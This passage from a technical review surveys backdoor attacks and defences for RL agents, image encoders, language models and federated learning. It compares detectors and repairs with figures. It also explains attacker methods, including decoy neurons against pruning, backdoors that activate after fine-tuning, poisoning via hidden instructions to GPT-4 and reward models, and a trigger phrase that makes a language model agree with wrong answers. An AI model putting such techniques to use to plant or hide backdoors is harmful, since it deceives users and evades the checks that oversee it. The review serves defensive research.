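Plan2Cleanse also looks for moves that make the agent fail, but uses a tree search instead of training a probing agent. From a given state, the search tries possible opponent moves in a simulator, observes how the suspect agent responds, and concentrates on the branches where the agent's return is lowest. If moves can take any value in a range, the search usually samples close to the best move found so far and sometimes samples at random.

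The following figures give the share of searches that found a trigger, each with up to 1,000 episodes. The last two rows are for a simulated mobile network, where a malicious phone sends the trigger as a sequence of signals:

| Suspect agent | Random moves | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 58.6% | 59.5% | 94.6% |
| Humanoid | 3.0% | 60.9% | 99.7% |
| Network controller, easily triggered | 1.3% | 94.9% | 93.6% |
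| Network controller, rarely triggered | 1.5% | 12.1% | 73.5% |

In the ant race, random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse, so success there is weak evidence that a sophisticated search helps. Plan2Cleanse's advantage is clearest for the rarely triggered controller, although it missed the trigger in about a quarter of searches. It found no triggers in clean agents.

For Atari games, the defence searches parts of the screen instead of moves. It divides each screen into 49 squares and paints over one at a time. If the agent's action repeatedly changes when the same square is covered, that square probably contains the trigger. This works for a small patch but would be less suitable for a trigger spread across the screen.

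After Plan2Cleanse finds a trigger, it can protect the agent without changing its weights. When the opponent makes a move close to a known trigger move, the defence simulates several alternative actions for the agent and chooses the one with the highest return over the next few steps. Otherwise, the agent plays as usual. This protection never starts if the search missed the trigger.

With the trigger present, Plan2Cleanse raised the humanoid's win rate from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 39.7% for PolicyCleanse. A clean agent won 47.0%, so some of the gain probably came from planning ahead, which would help any agent. In the ant race, Plan2Cleanse did worse than PolicyCleanse, with 31.3% against 40.3%.

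The user doesn't need the policy's weights or any clean data, but does need a simulator that

- starts from any state the agent might be in,
- lets the user choose the opponent's moves or alter the image,
- runs the suspect policy, and
- reports the rewards that follow.

A simulator used to protect the agent during use must also be fast. Replacing each action took about 2,000 simulated steps for the robots. For the network controller, it took about 50 steps and 26 milliseconds, which is within the time such systems allow. The researchers expect short plans to tolerate moderate errors in the simulator. But the simulator must come from a source the user trusts, because the Daze attack showed that a malicious simulator can behave differently when the trigger is present.

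### How BehaviorGuard works

BehaviorGuard doesn't try to find the trigger. It monitors the probabilities that the policy gives to each action and looks for departures from normal. The user first records clean runs and calculates the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the probability of each action $k$. If $p_{t,k}$ is that probability at step $t$ of a new run, the drift score is

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left(\frac{p_{t,k}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k+\epsilon}\right)^2,$$

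where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose three actions have average probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the policy now gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the score is 1. If it gives them 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the score is almost 38.

A second measure, the tail statistic, is the share of a run's steps that have unusual drift scores. To calculate it, the defence estimates how densely the scores cluster around each value. A step counts as unusual if the density at its score is below the 5th percentile for clean runs, so about 5% of the steps in a clean run should count as unusual.

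The defence then converts the run's average drift score and its tail statistic into z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations each lies above its average over clean runs. It adds the two z-scores and divides the sum by $\sqrt{2}$, so z-scores of 1.5 and 2 give about 2.5. The defence flags the run if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs.

It therefore also flags about 5% of clean runs by design. If an attacker used the trigger in one run out of 1,000, the operator would get about 50 false alarms for each real attack.

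To correct the agent during a run, BehaviorGuard compares each step's drift score with the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs. After five scores in a row above that threshold, it starts replacing the agent's actions, each with a probability of one half. The replacement is the most common action at the same step in the clean runs, regardless of the agent's current observation.

Waiting for five high scores prevents many unnecessary corrections. But the backdoor can control at least four actions before the defence intervenes, which may be too late if a single wrong turn causes a crash.

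### BehaviorGuard's results

Researchers measure a detector's quality by its AUC, the probability that a random backdoored run gets a higher score than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. BehaviorGuard's AUC was above 0.90 in all four Atari games and between 0.96 and 0.98 in three competitive games. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected 88–92% of triggered runs in the competitive games.

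Some of the returns and win rates in *BehaviorGuard* were as follows. The last column is for a team of agents trained with an algorithm called QMIX:

| | Breakout | Space Invaders | Ant race, wins | Team task, wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 445 | 722 | 49.9% | 99.1% |
| Trigger, no defence | 33 | 114 | 18.8% | 21.9% |
| Trigger, projection | 221 | 429 | – | – |
| Trigger, BIRD | 404 | 653 | 42.4% | 95.1% |
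| Trigger, SHINE | 571 | 952 | 45.2% | 98.6% |
| Trigger, BehaviorGuard | 518 | 783 | 49.7% | 96.9% |

BehaviorGuard did best on attacks that don't cause an obvious loss of reward in training. The researchers measured the share of lost performance that each defence restored, with 1 meaning all of it. Against an attack with bounded rewards, BehaviorGuard restored 1.09, SHINE 0.72 and BIRD 0.64. Against a trigger that moved around the four corners of the screen, they restored 0.98, 0.88 and 0.74.

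In Breakout, however, the agent with BehaviorGuard surprisingly scored higher when the trigger was present (518) than when it was absent (465). These scores are averages over 1,000 games, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The researchers attribute such gains to "regularization effects", but they don't explain why replacing actions without regard to the current screen should improve play.

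The paper also doesn't explain how the drift score was calculated for the competitive games. The score needs a separate probability for each action, but the robots in these games choose from a continuous range of movements. The paper lists continuous actions as future work.

### Does a backdoored policy drift without the trigger?

*BehaviorGuard* claims that a backdoor slightly shifts a policy's action probabilities even when the trigger is absent. If this is true, a user could discover a backdoor before an attacker used it. The evidence is a comparison of clean policies with ones poisoned by TrojDRL and BACKDOORL. The backdoored policies' drift scores were more spread out than those of clean policies in Breakout, but more tightly clustered in simulated sumo wrestling.

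A detector that flags only high and unusual scores can miss the second pattern. With the drift score and tail statistic alone, the AUC in competitive games was only 0.80–0.84. The higher figures came from adding a measure of how quickly the density of the scores changes from step to step.

The claim also conflicts with the paper's own description of a backdoored policy as indistinguishable from a clean one on normal inputs. Two clean agents can also play equally well with different action probabilities, because training is partly random. The researchers compared several policies of each kind but don't say how many. They also didn't test InfrectroRL, whose altered neurons stay inactive on normal screens, so there is little reason to expect its action probabilities to shift. In the competitive games, the detection test compared clean runs with triggered ones, so it shows that BehaviorGuard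 can recognise an active backdoor but doesn't show that it can recognise an inactive one.

The source of the clean runs also affects what BehaviorGuard can detect. The paper assumes that the user has only downloaded the policy and can't retrain it, and suggests taking the clean runs from old records or a limited number of trial runs. If the user runs the downloaded policy in a place without the trigger, any permanent shift becomes part of the baseline. BehaviorGuard can then detect a change when the trigger appears, but not a backdoor that is still inactive. Comparison with a different policy known to be clean might reveal a permanent shift, but a user who had such a policy could use it instead.

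A trial run is safe only if the trigger is absent, which is hard to guarantee for a natural trigger. The user also has to record new clean runs after updating the policy or when the agent faces new opponents. The researchers have not yet tested adaptive attackers who train a policy to keep its drift low.

### Cost, access and coverage

The last three columns show where researchers have tested each defence:

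| Defence | What the user needs | Reported cost | Single agents | Competitors | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Clean states and control of the policy's inputs | 2.2 hours | Yes, but it misses triggers inside the safe subspace | No | No |
| PolicyCleanse | A simulator with rewards, and the weights for repair | About 2.5 hours per search, plus 2 for repair | No | Yes | No |
| BIRD | The weights and an environment for retraining | 1.3 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
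| SHINE | The weights and an environment for retraining | 6.8 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan2Cleanse | A simulator that can start from any state | 50 to about 2,000 simulated steps per replaced action | Yes | Yes | No |
| BehaviorGuard | Action probabilities and clean runs | 35 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The times for projection, BIRD, SHINE and BehaviorGuard come from the same Atari tests and include 1,000 games played with the defence in place. Without a defence, those games took 14 minutes. BIRD and SHINE do nearly all their work in advance and don't slow the agent down afterwards. BehaviorGuard added about two and a half minutes to the games. With projection they took 77 minutes, which could rule it out for an agent that has to react quickly.

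## What can the user of a pre-trained model do?

The user of a pre-trained model usually has its weights and some clean data for their own task. They have neither the provider's training data nor a trusted copy of the model for comparison. They also can't count on fine-tuning to remove a backdoor, since some survive it. But they can take their time, change any weight and test the result before deployment. A user with only remote access can do little more than filter the inputs and check the outputs.

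### Fine-Pruning

Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign network that were active only when the trigger was present. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) bases a defence on this. The user prunes the network one neuron at a time, starting with the least active on clean inputs. When accuracy on clean data has fallen by a set amount, the user stops pruning and fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

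Liu and colleagues tested networks that recognised faces, spoken digits and traffic signs, and pruned only the last convolutional layer. The attack success rate (ASR) dropped sharply once 68–82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. A user doesn't know the trigger and can't measure the ASR, so they have to use clean accuracy to decide when to stop pruning. When Liu and colleagues stopped after a 4% loss in clean accuracy, pruning alone had cut the ASR to 0% for faces, 13% for speech and 35% for signs.

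An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that clean inputs also use, and leave the neurons that clean inputs don't activate in place as decoys. When the face network was attacked this way, pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness. If clean inputs never activate a neuron, its weights have a gradient of zero and fine-tuning leaves them as they were. If the backdoor shares neurons with the ordinary task, fine-tuning does change them. The two steps therefore complement each other, as the ASRs show:

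| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces, attacker expects pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech, attacker expects pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Signs, attacker expects pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

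Fine-Pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack success rates for traffic signs are higher partly because any wrong answer counted as a success. All three networks were convolutional and used ReLU units, which output zero when inactive, and Liu and colleagues did not claim that the defence would work on other kinds of network. They also warned that an attacker might find weights that, after fine-tuning on clean data, give an accurate network that still contains the backdoor.

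### Neural Cleanse

Fine-Pruning changes the model whether or not it has a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, which Wang, Yao and colleagues presented in 2019, first tests for one. For each class, it uses trigger inversion to find the smallest area, called the mask, that a pattern has to cover to make the model assign images from other classes to that class. A backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's target class, so the mask for that class should be unusually small.

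Suppose the search produces these mask sizes, in pixels, for a model with ten classes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 98 | 116 | 84 | 104 | 24 | 122 | 90 | 102 | 110 | 94 |
| Distance from the median | 2 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 76 | 22 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 6 |

The median size is 100, and the median of the distances (the MAD) is 10. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation for normally distributed data, which gives 14.8. Each class's anomaly index is its distance divided by this number:

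$$\frac{|24-100|}{14.8} \approx 5.1 \ \text{ for class 4}, \qquad \frac{|122-100|}{14.8} \approx 1.5 \ \text{ for class 5}.$$

A class is considered suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so the test flags class 4. Class 4 would stand out less against the ordinary mean and standard deviation because it distorts both.

A threshold of 2 can cause false alarms. If the mask sizes of a clean model were normally distributed, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median. About 21% of clean models with ten classes would then have at least one class flagged, and this share grows with the number of classes. Real mask sizes may not follow this distribution, so users have to measure the false-positive rate on clean models like their own.

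The method also relies on one small pattern working on nearly every image. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that such searches work against reusable patches but are less effective against triggers that vary from image to image.

### Encoders without classes

Neural Cleanse searches a model's classes, and an encoder has none until someone adds a classifier. The user can add one and scan the result, but in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) showed how this can fail. They planted a backdoor in an encoder so that triggered images had the features of a house number 1, then trained three classifiers on it. The anomaly index was 2.18 for house numbers, just above the threshold, but only 1.23 for everyday objects and 1.49 for German traffic signs, neither of which has a matching class.

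A backdoor aimed at house numbers can also matter to a user who classifies traffic signs, because the new classifier may well give all triggered images the same wrong label, as in the two-dimensional example. Feng and colleagues did not report an ASR for those two tasks. Scanning classifiers also doesn't help repository maintainers who want to check an encoder before anyone adapts it, or people who use CLIP by comparing images with captions.

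Their own method, DECREE, looks for the cluster of features that the trigger creates. They measured how similar the features of 1,024 random images were, using cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction:

| Encoder | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

DECREE searches for a small pattern that has this effect. Let $t$ be the pattern and $a$ a mask whose entries run from 0 (keep the pixel) to 1 (replace it). For $N$ clean images, the search solves

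$$\min_{a,\,t}\ \lVert a\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,q}\cos\big(h(x'_p),\,h(x'_q)\big) \ge \beta, \qquad x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t .$$

The condition requires the altered images to have almost identical features, whatever those features are, so the user doesn't need to know the attacker's target. Any encoder will produce identical features if the pattern covers the whole image, so the user measures how much of the image it has to cover. In a later test, Jin and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.99 and flagged an encoder if the mask covered less than 10% of the image, which is the area of a square of about 71 × 71 pixels in a 224 × 224 image.

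Feng and colleagues report that their method, DECREE, detects backdoors with high accuracy across 444 encoders, even with little or none of the original training data. An older approach trains a second network to tell clean models from backdoored ones, and would need 2,048 examples of each. Feng and colleagues cite 48 hours for making one backdoored encoder, so making 2,048 would take more than 11 years of computing. But DECREE covers only image encoders and assumes a fixed trigger that works on images of every class except the target.

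### Distillation and input filters

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. As a defence, the user trains the suspect encoder to produce the same features as a clean reference encoder on clean images. MIMIC, one such method, concentrates on the layers that share the most information with the encoder's final output. The weakness of this approach is that it needs a clean reference. A user who already had a trusted encoder of equal quality could use it directly, and other users have to make a substitute, for instance by pruning the suspect encoder.

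Input filters try to reject triggered inputs without changing the model. STRIP mixes an input with other images and checks whether the model still gives the same answer, which may mean that a trigger is controlling it. DeDe trains a decoder to reconstruct an image from the encoder's features. If a trigger makes the encoder give a picture of a ship the features of a truck, the reconstruction should look different from the input. Filtering takes time for every input, and false alarms reject legitimate ones.

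### Seven defences against a hidden backdoor

Jin and colleagues tested seven defences against Poison-then-Hide, their backdoor that becomes active only after the user's fine-tuning. The task was to classify satellite photos into 45 types. The two detectors, Neural Cleanse and DECREE, failed on ResNet-50. Neural Cleanse flagged none of ten clean models, none of five released encoders and one of five adapted models, and for that one the true target class was not among the five it ranked as most suspicious. DECREE flagged no models. The likely reason is that both methods look for a trigger that covers a small area, whereas this one changes many pixels by at most 8 levels out of 255.

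The methods that repair a model often worked only for a while. Without a defence, the ASR on adapted ResNet-50 models was 87.1%:

| Repair of the adapted model | ASR after repair | ASR after more clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 20.1% | 47.6% |
| MIMIC, truly clean reference | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| MIMIC, pruned suspect as reference | 2.9% | 25.1% |

Pruning also reduced clean accuracy from 92.9% to 61.7%. The extra fine-tuning restored it to 92.4%, but brought back much of the backdoor. Fine-Pruning consists of pruning followed by fine-tuning, so the ASR of 47.6% after both steps is the fairer measure of that defence. Pruning the encoder before adapting it was even less effective, leaving an ASR of 60.5%.

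MARTINI, which reconstructs the trigger and retrains the model to ignore it, left an ASR of 81.5% after fine-tuning. But the starting figures for that test match those Jin and colleagues report elsewhere for the encoder before they hid the backdoor, so the test may not have used the version a user would download.

On ResNet-50, DeDe could barely tell triggered inputs from clean ones. It cut the ASR to 17.7% by rejecting most inputs, and accepted only 21.2% of clean ones. Among the triggered inputs it accepted, the ASR was 95.6%. These figures imply that it accepted about 18.5% of triggered inputs, slightly less than the share of clean inputs it accepted.

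CLIP-Inspector was the exception. It searches for triggers using images unrelated to the task, and it flagged all five backdoored CLIP models. After repair, clean accuracy was 95.1% and the attack success rate was 2.15%, about chance level for 45 classes. The method works only on CLIP models, and its false-positive rate is unknown because the test included no clean models.

### Searching language models for a trigger phrase

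In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small language model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user instead. A defender can't find such a phrase by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token sequences. A search also can't adjust a word gradually, the way Neural Cleanse adjusts a pixel.

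In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples. Their scanner therefore narrows the search for a trigger by first getting the model to reproduce fragments of its training data. It then looks for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's outputs and attention heads, the parts that relate words to one another. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues that a useful scanner cannot assume anything about the trigger or the hidden behaviour, and asks whether such a scanner can extract triggers with few false positives.

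The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, according to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors*. This is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false-positive rate precisely. A scanner with a true rate of 20% would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on them. The rate matters for a large repository, where even 1% would mean 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 clean models. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed working triggers in most but not all cases.

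This method is designed to find fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memory step on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 short texts that the model generated freely was about the subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. Wen and colleagues' backdoor depends on input length, so there is no phrase to find.

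A search may also find a phrase other than the attacker's. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also made backdoored models give harmful answers. These alternatives give a scanner more chances to detect the backdoor, but blocking the one phrase it finds may not make the model safe.

### Tests on internal activations

Other methods examine the model's internals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scored the same 512 texts by the model's activations, and the Harry Potter text came second. The first and third were a number and a piece of arithmetic, so someone would still have had to read the top results and recognise which one mattered.

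*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activity down into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the behaviour. Switching off different features suppressed it. The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it, which a user who only suspects a backdoor can't do.

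Few false-positive rates are available yet for these newer methods. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports rates of 5.2–7.6% on clean models for its detector, UNMASK, which needs only clean data to set its alarm threshold. UNMASK is designed for models that fill in hidden words in several passes instead of writing from left to right. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three backdoored and five clean models, too few for a reliable rate. The scanner classed clean models as "suspicious" because of minor anomalies, and an early version flagged a harmless tutorial on text encoding as an attack. A middle category reduces outright false positives, but the user must still decide what to do with a suspicious model.

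### How researchers test defences

*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, November 2025), a different review from the *SoK* on federated attacks, examined 183 papers on backdoor defences from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 60% of the defences work on a model after training. Most papers used three datasets and one to five attacks. The most common attacks were BadNets and a similar attack that blends a faint pattern into the image. The newest of the five most popular attacks dated from 2021.

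CIFAR-10 was the most common dataset. According to the review's introduction, more than 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but according to its conclusion, 73% were tested only on those two. The introduction's claim is safer, because a paper can use CIFAR-10 alongside harder data. ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photos in 1,000 classes, appeared in about 20% of papers.

About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker, although the introduction claims that researchers almost never test against one. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run, and fewer than half reported clean accuracy. Most also didn't discuss how the defence affects a model without a backdoor, which is probably what most users have.

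### Retests on harder images

Abad and colleagues then retested 16 of the defences against five attacks, with MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K as the data and four types of network. About half of these defences need control of training or the training data, so someone who downloads a finished model can't use them. The following five can work on a finished model. The figures are averages for CIFAR-100:

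| Defence | When it acts | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAD (distillation) | before use | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| I-BAU | before use | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| AIBD | before use | 3.6% | 2.8% | 17.4% |
| Scale-Up | during use | 62.4% | 61.2% | 78.0% |
| BadExpert | during use | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |

AIBD had the lowest attack success rate because it left the model nearly useless. BadExpert preserved accuracy but stopped few attacks. NAD offered the best compromise, although a clean model treated with NAD scored 14 points lower than one treated with BadExpert, so a user whose model had no backdoor would lose a lot of performance by applying NAD.

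On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift kept clean accuracy high (66–80%) with an ASR of at most 1%. NAD and I-BAU severely reduced accuracy, and some other defences ran out of time or memory. However, Metasift works by sorting the training data, which the user of a pre-trained model doesn't have.

In a separate test, Neural Cleanse and two other detectors generally recognised successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus, an attack whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. Over ten repeats of one BadNets experiment, the attack success rate also fluctuated widely by chance for more than half of the defences.

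Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made some look worse than they are. Their five attacks were fixed and not designed against any particular defence, although they write that they tested adaptive attacks. The retest therefore shows how well the defences work on harder data and against unfamiliar triggers. The decoy neurons in *Fine-Pruning* are better evidence for how defences perform against attackers who know them.

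The retest covered only image classifiers, so its rankings and percentages don't apply to language models or agents. Of the 160 defences in the review that Abad and colleagues sorted by data type, only 20 had worked on more than one. The lessons about method do apply to other kinds of model. A low ASR means little without the clean accuracy, and a defence tuned to one kind of attack may miss another, as BIRD and SHINE did with agents.

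### What a signature proves

Users can also check where a model came from. The publisher can digitally sign a short fingerprint of the model file, and the user can then recompute the fingerprint and check it against the signature. The check fails if even one weight has changed since the publisher signed the file.

Checking the publisher's signature protects against someone who alters the file on its way to the user, takes over an old account name or uploads a tampered copy under a similar name, if the user already knows which key belongs to the real publisher. Abbasi and colleagues recommend provenance controls for tampered weights because cleaning the training data can't prevent such attacks. They also describe attacks in which changing a single bit in memory activates a backdoor while the model is running, which a signature check at download would not detect.

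A valid signature does not show that the training was clean. An honest provider may have collected poisoned web pages without noticing, and a model backdoored by a dishonest employee would still carry the company's genuine signature. An attacker can also sign a backdoored model under their own name. When someone fine-tunes a signed model and publishes the result, the original signature no longer matches, so the user has to trust the new publisher as well.

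Provenance is still useful if someone discovers a backdoor later. Users who recorded the source and fingerprint of each model can check whether they have the affected version, and a provider that kept its training data can search it for the trigger.

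## What happens when one system combines these kinds of training?

Many systems use more than one of these kinds of training. A company might download a language model, fine-tune it on its customers' phones through federated learning, and then train it with rewards to carry out tasks. A backdoor can enter at any stage, and the defences used at the next stage may not be designed to detect it.

| Stage | Who could attack? | What can the defender see? | What does the next party inherit? |
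|---|---|---|---|
| One party pre-trains the model | The publisher, or someone who poisons its training text | The finished weights, but usually not the training data | The starting weights and any backdoor in them |
| Many clients fine-tune it | Malicious clients | Their updates, or only the sum, but none of their data | The joint model, with any old backdoor that survived and any new one |
| A company trains it with rewards | A supplier of preference data, a reward model or a simulator | The rewards and the model's behaviour in training | The finished model |

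If the publisher has planted the backdoor, the server in the second stage finds nothing when it checks the clients' updates, because the clients are honest. In the third stage the trigger never appears, so the rewards look normal, and the training may leave the backdoor almost intact, as it did in Zhan and colleagues' coding agents. An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the third stage. BadGPT, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, hides one in the reward model, which passes it on to the language model.

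None of the experiments below follows a single backdoor through all three stages. They combine two kinds of training at a time.

### A frozen feature extractor

Hallaji and colleagues explain that federated transfer learning, in its broad sense, lets organisations train together even if they have different customers and record different things about them. *Let's Focus* (Arazzi and colleagues, 2024) studied a simpler version for image classification. The server trains a network on public images and sends it to the clients, which freeze its convolutional layers and jointly train only the final layers on their private images.

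Freezing the filters makes an ordinary backdoor hard to plant. In BadNets, training produced filters that responded to the trigger, but a malicious client can't change frozen filters. If the filters don't respond to a small square, a cat with the square has almost the same features as any other cat. Training on that image with the label "dog" then mostly makes the final layers confuse cats with dogs. When Arazzi and colleagues used a square trigger on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.8% to 75.4%, and the attack success rate (ASR) was only 17.6%.

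Their own attack uses features that the frozen layers already recognise. The attacker first runs GradCam, a tool that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on a network's answer. The trigger goes over those parts. It is a pattern optimised to affect the network in the same way as real images of the target class. With three malicious clients out of ten, the ASRs were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10 (similar photos) | House numbers | Traffic signs |
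|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed square | 17.6% | 11.6% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| A3FL | 31.2% | 24.3% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Optimised pattern in a corner | 32.3% | 22.3% | 7.8% | 18.9% |
| The same, with noise over the main features | 40.0% | 26.7% | 23.4% | 33.3% |
| Optimised pattern over the main features | 91.1% | 73.3% | 72.1% | 86.5% |

The full attack lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. Position matters, since the same kind of pattern did far worse in a corner, even when noise hid the original object.

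The number of malicious clients made surprisingly little difference. With one among 100, the ASR was still above 60% on all four datasets. Arazzi and colleagues count this as a strength of the attack, but a trigger that covers the main object with features of another class might fool even an unpoisoned model, as an adversarial example does. Their main results don't include the ASR for such a model, so it's unclear how much of the attack's success comes from the backdoor.

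If the trigger does work partly in this way, the updates contain little for defences to detect. Krum, trimmed mean and FLAME mostly left the ASR unchanged, even though Arazzi and colleagues gave trimmed mean the true number of malicious clients. The exception was traffic signs, where all three weakened the attack, but larger triggers still had an ASR above 50%. FoolsGold, which weights clients by how similar their updates are, raised the ASR on every dataset.

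The server can also defend earlier, while it trains the feature extractor. A defence called KDk gives each public image a noisy label that divides the probability among similar classes. On CIFAR-10, a picture of a cat might be labelled 55% cat and 22.5% each for two other animals. KDk cut the ASR on house numbers from 72.1% to 32.2% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.2 points. On the other three datasets, the ASR was still between 61.1% and 84.4%. Arazzi and colleagues believed theirs was the first backdoor attack on federated transfer learning, and they found no defence designed for it.

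Freezing layers restricts malicious clients, but it can also protect a backdoor that a malicious provider has already put in the server's model. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoors survived only when the user left the poisoned layers frozen.

### Backdoors that every client inherits

In Li and colleagues' 2023 experiments, the joint model contained the backdoor before the clients began training it. The server asked GPT-4 for 10,000 training examples, but the attacker had added a hidden instruction to put a trigger in some of them and label them wrongly. The paper gives the poisoning rate as 20%, but its printed instructions specify 10%. The server trained a small text classifier on these examples and sent it to the clients, who trained it further on clean data for 50 rounds. For images, GPT-4 wrote the prompts for an image generator, and the trigger was a tennis ball in a picture of a dog.

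Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, extended the attack to systems in which the server uses the generated examples again in each round to combine the clients' models. In both papers, the comparison was an ordinary attack by malicious clients on a clean starting model. The following ASRs are for evenly divided data, with the server picking some of the clients in each round:

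| Task | No attack | Ordinary client attack | Inherited backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (2023) | 22.3% | 65.8% | 99.8% |
| News topics (2023) | 1.2% | 7.5% | 93.8% |
| CIFAR-10, tennis ball (2023) | 8.1% | 6.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10 (2024) | 3.9% | 4.0% | 96.4% |
| CIFAR-100 (2024) | 0.5% | 7.3% | 89.6% |

The ordinary attack in the 2023 tests was weak because only one client in 100 poisoned its data, and that client didn't enlarge its update. With only ten clients, all taking part in every round, the same attack reached an ASR of at least 98.5% on both text tasks, about as high as the inherited backdoor. An inherited backdoor therefore helps the attacker most in large systems, where a single client has little influence.

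The 2023 experiments are also a better test of whether an inherited backdoor lasts, because in the 2024 version the server trains on the poisoned examples in every round, which renews the backdoor. In the 2023 experiments, the backdoor's attack success rate on text declined slightly over the 50 rounds, as expected with clean training.

### Why comparing updates can't reveal them

Let $w_0$ be the starting weights, and suppose that clients $i$ and $j$ return $w_0+\Delta_i$ and $w_0+\Delta_j$. The difference between their models is

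$$(w_0+\Delta_i)-(w_0+\Delta_j)=\Delta_i-\Delta_j .$$

An update is the difference between the weights a client returns and the starting weights, so any backdoor in the starting weights cancels out. Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, which is 5.0 in the poisoned starting model and would be 1.0 in a clean one. Three honest clients return 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0. Their updates are 0.1, −0.1 and 0, which are small and similar, and the average leaves the weight at 5.0.

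The starting weights influence every client's update, because all clients begin training from them, so the backdoor doesn't make any one client's update stand out. FLTrust has the same problem even though it doesn't rely on a majority, because the server calculates its own update from the same poisoned model.

Such defences could protect an inherited backdoor. If one client's data happened to contain the trigger with correct labels, training on it would push the weight back towards 1.0. Krum or FLAME would then reject that client's update as an outlier, or norm clipping would shrink it.

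*Hammer and Anvil* (2025), a theory of federated backdoors, describes a dilemma for malicious clients. If their updates differ a lot from honest ones, outlier detection finds them more easily, but if they differ only a little, a defence that slightly alters the finished model can easily remove the backdoor. An attacker who controls the starting model avoids this dilemma, because that model can already contain a strong backdoor without any client sending an unusual update.

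The 2023 paper only argues that existing defences would miss inherited backdoors, while the 2024 paper reports that both robust aggregation and repairs after training gave too little protection. Other defences that examine the joint model may still work. In *Client-Side Patching against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), clients search the joint model for possible triggers and train it to ignore them, much as they do in FLIP. The method was designed for attacks by malicious clients, but the search doesn't depend on who planted the backdoor.

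The server can also scan the starting model before the first round, using the same tools that any other user of a pre-trained model would use. It would have to test the joint model again later, because a backdoor like Poison-then-Hide appears only after fine-tuning.

### Language models with adapters

Clients can rarely afford to retrain and send all the weights of a large language model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the work by freezing each original weight matrix $W$ and adding the product of two much smaller matrices:

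$$W' = W + BA .$$

Clients train and send only $A$ and $B$, which together form an adapter. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter of about 16.8 million numbers for LLaMA2-7B, which has about 6.7 billion weights. The adapter was therefore about 0.25% of the model's size.

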